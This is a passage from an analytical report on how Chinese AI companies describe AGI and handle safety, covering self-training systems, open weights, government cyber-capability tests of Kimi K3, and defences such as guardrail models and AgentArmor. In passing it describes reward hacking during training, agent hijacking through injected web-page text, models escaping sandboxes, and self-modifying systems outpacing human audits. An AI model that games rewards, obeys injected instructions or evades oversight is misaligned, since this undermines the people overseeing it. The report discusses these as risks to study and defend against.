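Tang has some good replies. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix flaws in their own software, even if they can't afford an American model or their government won't let them send their code to one. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, depends on access to the weights, so releasing them lets universities everywhere do the research Zhipu says it is committed to. And if a rival's equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds little danger.

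None of these replies covers the first release of a model with a new dangerous ability. The Seoul promise was meant for this situation, since it required a company to decide before release how much risk was too much. Zhipu could hold to Tang's view of openness and also publish a risk threshold above which it would keep the weights private, a kind of rule that DeepSeek now has.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

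Tang ends his letter by claiming that "not reaching the summit is failure". In June, when Elon Musk guessed that a Chinese model might match Anthropic's Fable in the first quarter of 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. Both remarks are awkward for a company that promised in Seoul not to develop a model at all if it couldn't make the risks tolerable. Tang doesn't name any result in the letter that would make Zhipu stop, though he could say that stopping to fix a danger is part of a safe climb, and the line about safety as a condition of survival supports him.

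The conflict is greatest in self-training. Tang wants progress to go faster than human engineers can manage, but he also wants tight control and a clear view of the model's reasoning. If a system produces a new version every week and a proper audit by people takes a month, four more versions will exist by the time the auditors finish. Either the system waits for them and loses much of the speed, or other AIs do the auditing and someone has to check those. The axioms are also at risk, because a system that can change its own code and create its own training data might weaken its values without anyone intending it, and each generation would pass the change on.

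The sandbox, part of Tang's answer, can stop an unfinished system from damaging anything outside, provided the system can't break out. It gives less protection against a flaw that stays hidden during testing, because Zhipu eventually has to take the model out and sell it. Interpretability would matter most here, since researchers who could read a model's reasoning might catch the flaw before release. Tang says self-training and interpretability must advance together, which won't happen if self-training arrives years before interpretability methods work.

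On 17 September 2026, Tang gave an example of early self-improvement. According to Yicai, he described how Zhipu had adapted GLM-5.3-Flash to run on Chinese-made chips, with an agent based on GLM-5.3 doing most of the work. It took two weeks and let the system process 3.2 times as much text in a given time as before. Tang thought the real breakthrough was the layered checks that Zhipu's engineers had built, which let the agent find out whether each change had worked. Every task the agent completes can then become training material for its successors.

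He called this the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement, but said full recursive self-improvement was still far off. The model improves the system it runs on, which in turn serves the model. The example supports both statements. Making a model run faster suits an agent unusually well because a computer can measure the result within minutes, and humans had designed the measurements. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new model is honest or will still accept correction when it is more capable, so a loop that improves whatever it can measure will tend to improve speed before safety.

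By November Tang was speaking more directly about the danger. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang saw recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that could transform research but also create new risks for human oversight. His warning went further than what Liang had told his investors, but Tang didn't change course. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

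Such a model would make Zhipu's rules for internal use especially important. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it has formal risk rules for using models internally, covering AI research, hacking and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). It said it records all internal use, analyses it for abnormal behaviour and monitors suspicious outputs live. These precautions suit a self-training system, and the published tiers of DeepSeek's policy contain no equivalent. But Zhipu also said its internal rules are less strict than its rules for release, and there is a good argument for making them at least as strict for a model that trains itself.

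## Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun: the other start-ups

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was Tang Jie's student at Tsinghua, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Both men compare building AGI to climbing a mountain. Tang says not reaching the summit is failure. Yang described Moonshot as climbing an unknown snowy mountain in the dark. About a year later, he argued that AGI has no finish line, according to an interview summary in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*.

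### Moonshot: from a chatbot to open weights

Yang's reason for pursuing AGI resembles the curiosity that Liang Wenfeng expressed in 2023. "For us, it's about exploring the unknown", he says in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, where he likens AGI to the dark side of the moon, which is also the company's Chinese name. Tech Buzz China quotes another interview in which he said that AI was not about finding a market in the next year or two but about "how to change the world in the next ten to twenty years". He doesn't explain in either remark what the changed world should look like or who should benefit.

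Yang was more definite about his business plan. In an interview published on 21 February 2024 by Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, he said he wanted to combine OpenAI's "technology idealism" with ByteDance's "business philosophy" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*). ByteDance's business is consumer apps, and Moonshot's first product was one too. The Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023, could read 200,000 characters at once.

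Yang thought the lasting value of AI products would lie in personal interaction. He expected fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) to disappear in the long run, because a model that can reread everything a user has told it needs no retraining for that user, according to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*. This is a possible answer to Liang's story about the new employee, since the model would know who Xiao Wang is from reading two months of office messages. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model. That is perhaps 700,000 English words, enough for a small team's recent messages but not for a large company's. Rereading old messages also may not make a model better at the job, and Liang says nobody has solved that part of continual learning.

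Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Sacra's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, a note for investors, calls this a defensive move. It says DeepSeek and others had changed what customers expected of price and openness, and Chinese businesses wanted models they could run on their own machines. Moonshot didn't give this explanation itself, but it fits the timing. Yang's stated aim of exploring the unknown doesn't help settle why Moonshot released the weights, since a company can pursue that aim with closed models too.

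The defensive explanation fits Moonshot's later releases less well. In November 2025 it released K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time. K3 and K3.1 Pro followed in 2026, and Moonshot published their weights as well, although others were now trying to catch up with it. By then it may have had other commercial reasons, such as the share of revenue it wants from American cloud companies that host K3.

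Moonshot keeps some advantages for itself. It changed the standard MIT licence for its K2 models, which is why Willison calls them "not quite open source". It also sells access to new models before releasing their weights. K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July, and K3.1 Pro was on sale for twelve days before its weights came out.

### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

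This delay also gives outsiders time to test a model while Moonshot can still change its mind. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights.

The testers had K3 carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

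K3 did worse on a second test, which used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious result a model could achieve was to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the best American models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison measures hacking ability, not willingness. Even so, K3's compliance suggests that Moonshot either put little effort into making it refuse this kind of work or tried and failed.

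Moonshot does not appear to have published a safety framework. It is also missing from METR's December 2025 list, which covers companies that have published frameworks and those that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published one. So Moonshot has no public rule for deciding whether a result like K3's is acceptable, or whether a worse one would be.

This affects DeepSeek too, because its policy compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model. In autumn 2026, the strongest was Moonshot's for general ability and Zhipu's for hacking. Two companies with no published framework therefore help set the level of risk at which DeepSeek's stricter rules begin.

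### MiniMax: "Intelligence with Everyone"

Yan Junjie of MiniMax talks less about discovery than about who will get to use AI. He gave his fullest explanation in "Everyone's AI", a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which MiniMax (2025) published in English. He said that AGI would become a reality and that it "must serve the many, not the few". He expected that no company would achieve it alone and that companies would build it with their users. This may be why MiniMax's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone" rather than "for everyone".

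Yan did not define AGI in the keynote. In the summary of its listing document, MiniMax does not use the term but describes much the same thing, AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks". Olive Song, a senior researcher at the company, said "We can only know the definition of AGI when we achieve it" in an interview excerpted by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

The only danger Yan raised was monopoly, and he gave three reasons not to expect one. Companies train their models for different qualities, such as reliability or imagination, so different models will coexist. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models. And open models are catching up with closed ones. The first two reasons hold only if no model becomes much better than the rest at everything. If one did, an application could use many copies of it instead of several competing models.

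Yan also said that AI helped with over 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and that better models help build still better ones, which Liang and Tang also expect. If this process speeds up the leading company most, it could produce the monopoly that Yan rules out. He counters that the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with little is narrowing, because more of that power now goes into research, where good ideas and well-designed experiments also count. This argument is plausible, but it also suits a company with little computing power.

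For AI to belong to everyone, people have to be able to afford it. Yan said that the cost of running leading models had fallen about tenfold in a year and might fall tenfold again within two years. But he also said that a chat used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while a single agent task can use millions. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the number of tokens rises from 3,000 to 3 million, the bill is a hundred times larger. The agent does far more work for that money, so it may still be good value, but people who could barely afford the chat couldn't afford the agent.

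MiniMax is more optimistic in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It says that running the M2.5 model continuously at 100 tokens per second costs one dollar an hour, and concludes that $10,000 will keep four agents working for a year. At that rate, however, a single agent costs $8,760 a year. Four agents would fit the budget only at about 29 cents an hour each, so the company probably had a slower, cheaper service in mind.

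MiniMax's products had reached 236 million users by the end of 2025, and 73% of that year's revenue of $79 million came from outside mainland China. Two-thirds of the revenue came from products such as the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie. MiniMax has built models for text, video and sound from the start, whereas Liang rejected video generation as a distraction from intelligence. The company spent more than three times its revenue on research and development.

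In July 2026 MiniMax announced that Yan would back his talk of openness by giving 1% of the company's equity, out of his own shares, to support open-source AI developers over four years. The gift may earn MiniMax goodwill among developers it wants as customers, but it would still cost Yan more than talking about openness does.

### What MiniMax tells shareholders about risk

MiniMax warned prospective shareholders that people might misuse its models and that flawed answers could mislead people who relied on them. It focused on the consequences for the company, such as lawsuits, penalties and lost customers, as is normal in risk disclosures to investors. The most concrete of these risks was copyright. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025 over film characters in Hailuo's videos, and the company estimated the worst case at $75 million, nearly a year's revenue.

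In a section of its annual report on the security of products throughout their life, MiniMax promises ethics reviews, checks at each stage from the start of a project to its withdrawal, and measures against "improper, inappropriate, or manipulative content". Most of this is content control, with some prevention of misuse. The section includes no test results and no level of danger that would stop a release. MiniMax was more specific about the climate, reporting emissions of 567.36 tonnes and setting a target of cutting emissions per dollar of revenue by 55% by 2030. Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to report on the environment, which probably explains much of the difference.

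Manipulation deserves particular attention at MiniMax because of Talkie, where users chat with characters described in the listing document as "emotionally responsive". Talkie and its Chinese version had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. A companion that people return to every day could influence them, or make them dependent on it, without producing anything a filter would catch.

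People at MiniMax use "alignment" differently from most safety researchers. Yan describes differences in alignment as differences in the character a company gives its model. For Song, alignment means meeting experts' expectations rather than "abstract values", as the newsletter Turing Post puts it in its introduction to her interview. Song also described a problem that worries safety researchers. During reinforcement learning, she said, "the model tries its best to hack a lot of things", meaning that it looks for ways to score well without doing the task properly. She was talking about making training work, but the same tendency in a much more capable system is one way people could lose control of it.

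MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, nine months after the summit. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and a second Chinese company, 01.AI, signed at the same time. The Paris deadline for publishing a safety framework was three days away, and MiniMax could hardly have met it unless it already had one. According to METR's list, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks by December 2025, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

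### StepFun: AI in phones and cars

StepFun concentrates on putting its models into personal devices, cars and robots, according to Yicai Global's *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*. Its models run on more than 40 million smartphones, and it hopes to reach over a million vehicles through the carmaker Geely, according to Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China's next AI IPO contender*. In July 2026 it launched its own phone, with an operating system built around an AI agent called Amoo. The company wanted more control over how people use AI services, according to Caixin's *StepFun Aims to Bring AI to the Masses With Smartphone* (2026).

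These products show where StepFun expects people to use AI, but not why its founder, Jiang Daxin, wants to build AGI or what he thinks of its dangers. Jiang no longer sets the company's direction alone. In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman and took charge of overall strategy, especially selling AI in devices. Jiang remained chief executive, responsible for daily operations and research, according to Caixin's *StepFun Raises USD717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals*.

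The plan differs sharply from Liang's, which leaves robots until last. It also makes hijacking, the weakness CAISI found in agents built on a DeepSeek model, more important, because an agent that runs a whole phone may be able to reach its owner's messages, photos and bank account. But a company that controls the operating system can send a fix to every phone.

Like Moonshot, StepFun is absent from METR's list of Seoul signatories and published frameworks.

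### A shared view or a shared situation?

All three companies have less money and computing power than their American rivals, which explains much of what they have in common. Moonshot advertises K3's design as about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. MiniMax rents its computing power and avoids large long-term contracts, whereas Liang wanted to spend DeepSeek's new money on chips.

Price competition and foreign customers explain these companies' open weights better than a shared philosophy does. A business in Europe or America may hesitate to send its data to a Chinese company, but it can run an open model on its own machines. This matters a great deal to MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, and to Moonshot, which wants American cloud companies to sell its models. It matters less to StepFun, which has put more of its effort into reaching users through phones and cars.

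Yang and Yan are in similar circumstances but have different aims. Yang wants to find out what AI can become, while Yan wants many people to have it. If Yang built a model far ahead of everyone else's, keeping it closed would be consistent with his stated mission, since he could go on exploring. Yan would find it much harder to explain keeping such a model closed, unless MiniMax sold access so cheaply that almost anyone could use it.

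The three have also faced fewer direct questions about safety than their larger rivals. The Future of Life Institute graded Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek in July 2026 but none of these three, so they had no reason to fill in the survey in which Zhipu admitted that it had no published framework. All three are among nine Chinese developers that, as a group, published safety results for only 3.6% of their releases, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Moonshot and StepFun are preparing to list in Hong Kong, and their prospectuses will have to set out the main risks to their businesses. Moonshot's directors will have to decide what to tell investors about a model that can sometimes break into a company network by itself.

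## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu: AI inside large companies

Unlike the start-ups, which need good models to survive, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all had large businesses before ChatGPT existed, so their leaders have to explain what AGI would add to them. ByteDance seldom does this in public, Tencent has only recently begun to, and Baidu's founder has described AGI as far off. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone furthest by naming superintelligence as the goal. Two months earlier, MiniMax's founder was still talking about AGI.

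### Alibaba: Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Wu set out this goal on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's yearly event in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) prints the speech in English. Wu said that AGI, a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, "now appears inevitable" and would be only a first step towards superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. He said AGI should free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI should solve problems they can't in medicine, energy, climate and interstellar travel.

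He described three stages on the way:

1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from the text that people have put online, until they approach the best human performance in many subjects.
2. **Autonomous action.** People set the goals, and AI breaks them into steps and uses tools to carry them out. Wu placed the industry here in 2025.
3. **Self-iteration.** AI learns from raw data about the physical world, builds its own training systems and redesigns its own models, and so surpasses people.

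Wu and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng disagree about how much AI needs raw data. Wu argued that AI advanced fastest in mathematics and programming because people had already written down everything that matters in those fields, and that in most others it gets second-hand summaries. For example, a car company planning next year's model relies on customer surveys, but an AI with all the data from the cars themselves might design a much better one. Liang would rely mainly on text and leave the physical world until last. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't show which of them is right, because Wu had already said that text is enough in that field.

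Wu also asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future", and described how productive everyone would be, perhaps with the equivalent of 100 AI chips running for each person around the clock. He didn't discuss whether people could still correct or stop such a system. This omission matters because he expects models to run on every kind of device, remember what happens there and update their own parameters. If every copy keeps changing after release, a safety test of the original becomes less and less informative about the copies in use.

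ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence, and a break with such companies' usual caution when talking about AI. Wu had moved towards this position gradually. At the 2024 conference he said the world was still in the early stages of a transformation by AGI, according to the text published by Geopolitechs. In February 2025 he told investors that pursuing AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, shortly before the company announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years.

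### What Alibaba says in 2026

Alibaba still says its goal is superintelligence, but Wu now talks more about how much thinking machines will do. He repeated his stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025 (Zhang, 2025), the same day that DeepSeek's Chen Deli warned there of mass job losses. Wu presented freeing people from 80% of routine work as a gain, but this may be the same event that Chen presented as a danger, in which AI replaces most of what people are paid to do.

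At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) also reports that he expects machines to handle 99.9% of cognitive work, which is the same forecast, since 1,000 of every 1,001 units is 99.9%. Machine thinking would have to grow about 33,000-fold, or double fifteen times, to reach that level. Wu said in 2025 that the world's token use was doubling every two to three months. At that rate, and if tokens measured thinking, the growth would take between two and a half and four years.

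They probably don't measure it, since a model can spend thousands of tokens on a mistake. *阿里的蒸汽机时代* ("Alibaba's steam-engine age"), an essay on TMTPost's Chinese site, points out that Alibaba hasn't published its counting method. The essay treats the 1,000-fold figure as a strategic assumption about the size of the market.

Chinese coverage of the keynote mentions superintelligence, though Yicai Global's English report doesn't. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ("for machine thinking 1,000 times that of humans, Alibaba plans to do these three things"), reports that Wu's route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds training data and judges the results. Alibaba plans to enlarge later Qwen models to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters so that they can do longer and harder tasks and "move towards ASI".

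The company has also begun to try this. Over more than a month, Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 rounds of improving its own training without human involvement, and the updated model's score on an Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba (2026) credits the gain to both this automated work and other training techniques, so it is unclear how much came from self-improvement. In another experiment, the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours and reduced its area by 42%. Software could measure the results of both tasks, as in the example Zhipu's Tang Jie gave the same month.

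Other Alibaba executives describe its aims more modestly. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, told a Paris conference in June 2026 that the company was investing in every part of the AI industry instead of betting on one (Ye, 2026, *‘We’re all in’*). Asked on state television why Qwen had done so well, Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, credited "an entire full-stack technology system" (Geopolitechs, *A CCTV conversation*). Neither remark contradicts Wu's goal, but Zhou's answer did not mention the company's hope of building something smarter than people.

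### Why a cloud company gives models away

Wu wants Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns money from the services that run on it. Alibaba similarly gives away models and earns money by renting out the computers that run them. By September 2026 it had released over 460 Qwen models, which developers had downloaded more than 3 billion times, up from 300 models and 600 million downloads a year earlier. This strategy depends on foreign developers having access to Qwen, so Alibaba had a lot at stake when it and ByteDance attended the Commerce Ministry's 2026 meetings on restricting that access.

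The comparison is imperfect because a developer can download Qwen and run it on Amazon's computers, which earns Alibaba nothing. Alibaba has partly protected itself by keeping some of its best models closed. On the day of Wu's 2025 speech, it launched Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, through its paid service and its chatbot. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights, although Geopolitechs' introduction to the speech calls it open-source. Wu's commitment to openness therefore covers a large family of models, but not necessarily the strongest.

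### ByteDance: general intelligence behind a closed door

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has given no speech comparable to Wu's. The company's clearest statements come from Seed, the research division it set up in 2023. In a copy of its profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, ByteDance Seed says it is "dedicated to discovering new approaches to general intelligence" and hopes to deliver "societal benefits", but doesn't explain what those benefits are. The profile is partly a recruiting notice, and a promise of fundamental research appeals to the best applicants.

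But ByteDance has changed how some of its researchers work, which is better evidence than the profile. In January 2025 it started Seed Edge, a long-term research programme with its own computing power and more time between performance reviews, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge*. Reviews every few months give researchers good reason to avoid problems that may take three years. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, contrasted the programme with ByteDance's earlier habit of developing models quickly with fewer resources. It added that Zhang had personally talked to experts and encouraged work on basic questions.

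In the programme's launch post, ByteDance Seed proposed looking for more efficient replacements for next-token prediction, the task language models learn from, and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each parameter after an error. It proposed the same for the usual sequence of large-scale pretraining followed by alignment. Another topic is "intrinsic rewards and proactiveness in models". An intrinsic reward comes from inside the system, for example when it finds something new, and doesn't depend on a person or a test approving the result. Such rewards could produce a model that explores usefully without instructions or one that pursues aims nobody gave it, so the topic belongs as much to safety research as to research on capabilities.

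ByteDance keeps most of its flagship models closed. People use them through the Doubao chatbot, and businesses through ByteDance's cloud service, Volcengine, according to LabIndex's *ByteDance*. Exceptions include Seed-OSS-36B, a medium-sized model whose weights ByteDance published in August 2025. The company has less need than DeepSeek or Moonshot to win users by giving models away, because Doubao was China's most popular AI app in January 2026. Sun (2026) cites figures from research firm QuestMobile that put DeepSeek second and Tencent's Yuanbao a distant third.

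ByteDance hasn't cited safety as a reason for keeping its models closed, and its commercial interests are enough to explain the choice. Even so, a very capable closed model from ByteDance would be easier to control after release than an open one from a company that writes more about safety.

### Tencent: a slow start and a new chief scientist

In early 2024 Tencent's co-founder Pony Ma told staff that the company was not among the leaders in AI but was "not too behind", according to DT Next. He wanted Tencent to use its Hunyuan model to make its existing businesses more efficient. Under this approach, AI is used to improve games, advertising and messaging, and AGI plays little part.

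Ma was still careful two years later. "Tencent's style is to move forward steadily, step by step", he said in January 2026, as quoted in TMTPost's *Tencent to Roll out New AI-driven Social Feature for Its Yuanbao App*. He promised to balance users' needs against privacy and security in WeChat, and not to copy competitors, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration*. An agent inside WeChat might read private messages and make payments for a great many people, so one bad release could damage a product much of Tencent depends on. Ma's caution was about that risk rather than AGI, and Tencent still spent 1 billion yuan on cash gifts that winter to attract people to Yuanbao.

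The larger change came when Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher in his twenties, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. He also runs the Hunyuan models and the computing systems behind them, according to Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). Ma said that after Yao's arrival Tencent hired faster, reorganised its researchers and brought the Hunyuan and Yuanbao teams closer together. In March, Tencent announced a new Hunyuan model and an agent for WeChat, according to Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026).

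Yao has a longer-term aim than Ma usually describes. In June 2026 he said he wanted to build "a long-term, AGI-based organisation" in China that balances basic models, products and frontier research. 李 (2026), not the reporter who covered Alibaba's conference, recorded the remark for the Chinese outlet Huanqiu. Yao said many people in Silicon Valley expect everyone to be out of work in two years and are hurrying to make enough money to retire. He compared the present instead to the 1970s, when personal computers were new and most of their uses unknown. This forecast about the pace of change conveniently answers the criticism that Tencent is slow. A company can start late and still catch up in a twenty-year race, but not if Yao's former colleagues are right about the next two years.

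Tencent's executives don't all talk about AGI in the same way. Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, said at Davos in January 2026 that people imagine AGI as "one big super system", but that many kinds of model serve different purposes and customers want a choice. The remark comes from a press release by Tencent Cloud (2026), which has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a choice of models. Tong shared the stage with Yao in June when Yao described his AGI-based organisation.

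Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, its report on social value, expresses the belief that in the AGI era a commitment to equality, wide access and safety will help most people gain "ability, dignity and abundance". This comes closer to describing a good outcome than anything in Seed's profile, because it identifies who should benefit. However, a social responsibility report is where a company can make such a statement with the least commitment.

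### Baidu: applications first

Robin Li has been the most sceptical of the four companies' leaders about AGI. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said it was more than ten years away. Two months later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he urged the industry to compete over applications instead of models, saying that models were worth nothing without applications. He still emphasised applications at Baidu's own conference in November 2025, where he said that chips were capturing too much of the industry's value and that applications would create the most value in a healthy industry. He wanted companies to build AI into their ordinary work so that it would improve productivity and not just add to costs.

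This mission is to spread the use of AI, whoever makes the best model. Baidu released Ernie Bot in March 2023, before most of its Chinese competitors had a chatbot, and later lost its lead to them. That gives Li, its founder, an incentive to argue that models matter less than people think. But he was investing in uses of AI such as driverless taxis long before Baidu fell behind, so the argument isn't only an excuse.

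Li reversed his position on open weights. In April 2024 he predicted that open models would fall further behind, because Baidu could use its large closed model to train small ones that would outperform open models of the same size and cost less to run. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within a month, Baidu announced that it would open its next model family, and Li told investors he had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models can greatly help adoption. Baidu published the weights of ten Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June 2025.

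Li changed his mind about openness mainly because it attracts users. He didn't argue that it makes AI safer or that the technology should belong to everyone, as Tang Jie and MiniMax's Yan Junjie do. A company with Li's motive can close its models again when openness stops attracting users. When Baidu introduced the larger Ernie 5.0 that November, it kept the weights private and offered the model through its own app and cloud service.

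### Four kinds of safety work

Each of these companies employs far more people on some form of safety than a start-up could. Most of these people work on content or security, and there is much less visible work on alignment or extreme risks.

**Content moderation** is the oldest kind. Companies that run search engines, video apps or messaging services in China must find and remove forbidden material, and the same skills apply to chatbots. Baidu sells businesses a service that screens the questions and answers of their language models. Alibaba went further in September 2025 by publishing Qwen3Guard, a family of open guardrail models in three sizes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the models classify text in 119 languages and dialects as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The last label covers cases where people disagree or the context matters, so a children's app can block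 them while a research tool allows them. One version checks each token as the main model generates it and can stop an answer partway through.

Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, self-harm, personal data, copyright, jailbreaks and politically sensitive topics. These cover content control and some misuse. It has no category for a model that resists shutdown or deceives its operator, and a text classifier would be poorly suited to detecting one. Unlike DeepSeek's filter for R1, Qwen3Guard is free to download and run alongside a model.

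**Security teams** protect systems from attackers. Tencent's Zhuque Lab publishes AI-Infra-Guard, free software that looks for known weaknesses in AI systems, inspects the tools that agents connect to and tests models against jailbreaks. *AgentArmor* (2025), by ByteDance researchers, describes a defence against agent hijacking. The system treats the record of an agent's actions like a computer program and traces where each piece of information came from. If text on a web page leads the agent to email a password, the system can recognise that an untrusted source has influenced a sensitive action and block the email.

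Alibaba's cloud division sells such protections. In September 2026 it announced a sandbox that isolates agents and AgentCore, a platform that runs agents, manages their permissions and records their actions. In *阿里云WAIC论坛* ("Alibaba Cloud's forum at the World AI Conference"), 赵 lists security governance among the things cloud companies now compete on. This gives Alibaba a commercial reason to make its protections good, at least against the risks its customers notice. A bank will pay to stop an agent from moving money without approval, but no single customer has much reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence.

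**Alignment research** aims to make the model itself behave as people intend. Alibaba's AI governance group published *Oyster-I* (2025), which tries to replace flat refusals with helpful guidance. For example, someone in distress who asks how to hurt themselves should get support, not just a refusal. This kind of alignment is about good judgement towards users, and there is much less published work on controlling highly capable systems. Alibaba had only four papers in the Future of Life Institute's count of research on extreme risks. ByteDance's Seed lists responsible AI among its research areas but has published nothing on loss of control as specific as its plans for replacing backpropagation.

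None of the four companies seems to have published a policy for frontier risks like DeepSeek's. China Economic Review reports that a group of nine developers, including these four, had released safety results at or before launch for just 1.1% of their models. The companies may have internal rules, but outsiders can't find out what result would stop Alibaba from releasing Qwen 4, or ByteDance from giving a new model to hundreds of millions of Doubao users.

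The gap is most serious at Alibaba because Wu has said it is building toward self-iteration, which he describes as the stage in which AI surpasses people. Qwen3.8-Max has already spent a month improving its own training without human involvement. Qwen3Guard could check the text such a model writes, and a sandbox could limit what it can access, but neither sets a capability level at which someone must stop the run and examine the model.

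### Does the business explain the mission?

Most of these statements fit how the parent company makes its money. Baidu earns much of its money from search advertising, which chatbots threaten, and Li says value lies in applications. Tencent owns an app where people already talk, pay and play, so Ma wants AI to fit into it without upsetting anyone. ByteDance's apps have enormous audiences, and it keeps its best models for those apps and its cloud customers.

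Wu's talk of superintelligence is less of an exception than it looks, because Alibaba's cloud division would benefit from the demand, even if an online retailer doesn't need superintelligence. In the quarter to June 2026 Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business had revenue of 48.4 billion yuan, 45% more than a year before, but the company's capital spending was 67.7 billion, according to *阿里的蒸汽机时代*. It spent 44.7 billion yuan more cash than it brought in. The essay argues that Alibaba is betting there will be enough work for machines to fill its data centres, which Wu wants to expand to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. A chief executive who has to justify that spending has a strong incentive to predict that machines will do 1,000 times as much thinking as people. In March 2026 Alibaba grouped its models and AI apps into a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, named after the tokens it sells. Forrester,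 a research firm that advises businesses, similarly described superintelligence as perhaps a distant goal and the cloud strategy as the practical part.

This explanation is incomplete. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also rent out computing power, and the head of Tencent's cloud business played down AGI at Davos. Alibaba was already a cloud company in 2024, when Wu said much less. The difference since then is the scale of its investment. Wu may have invested heavily because he believes in superintelligence, or he may talk about it because he has invested heavily. The self-improvement runs are some evidence that he believes in it, although a better Qwen also brings in cloud customers.

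A long fall in demand for computing power would help show whether Wu's goal of superintelligence is a conviction or a sales forecast. It would look like a conviction if Alibaba cut its data centre plans but kept paying for research into self-improving models, and more like a sales forecast if Wu stopped mentioning superintelligence in his speeches once the orders disappeared.

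## State doctrine and how it reaches company statements

The leaders of all nine companies have to consider the Chinese state as well as customers and shareholders. Since 2017, Chinese officials have published plans, speeches and safety guidance on AI, and founders repeat phrases from them. State doctrine here means the goals and phrases in these texts, which are mostly about growth, self-reliance and control and barely mention AGI.

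### What the official texts ask for

The oldest of the main texts is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals up to 2030. Xi Jinping gave his priorities on 25 April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body of about two dozen leaders. The official account is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). That August, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan for spreading AI through the economy, usually called AI Plus. The current five-year plan, for 2026–2030, dates from March 2026. The third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September.

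| Text | Growth and use | Self-reliance | Open source | Safety and control | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | World's main AI innovation centre by 2030 | First-rate Chinese theory, algorithms and chips | A basic principle | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI | One disputed phrase |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | AI throughout industry | Main theme, especially chips and basic software | Not mentioned | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Not mentioned |
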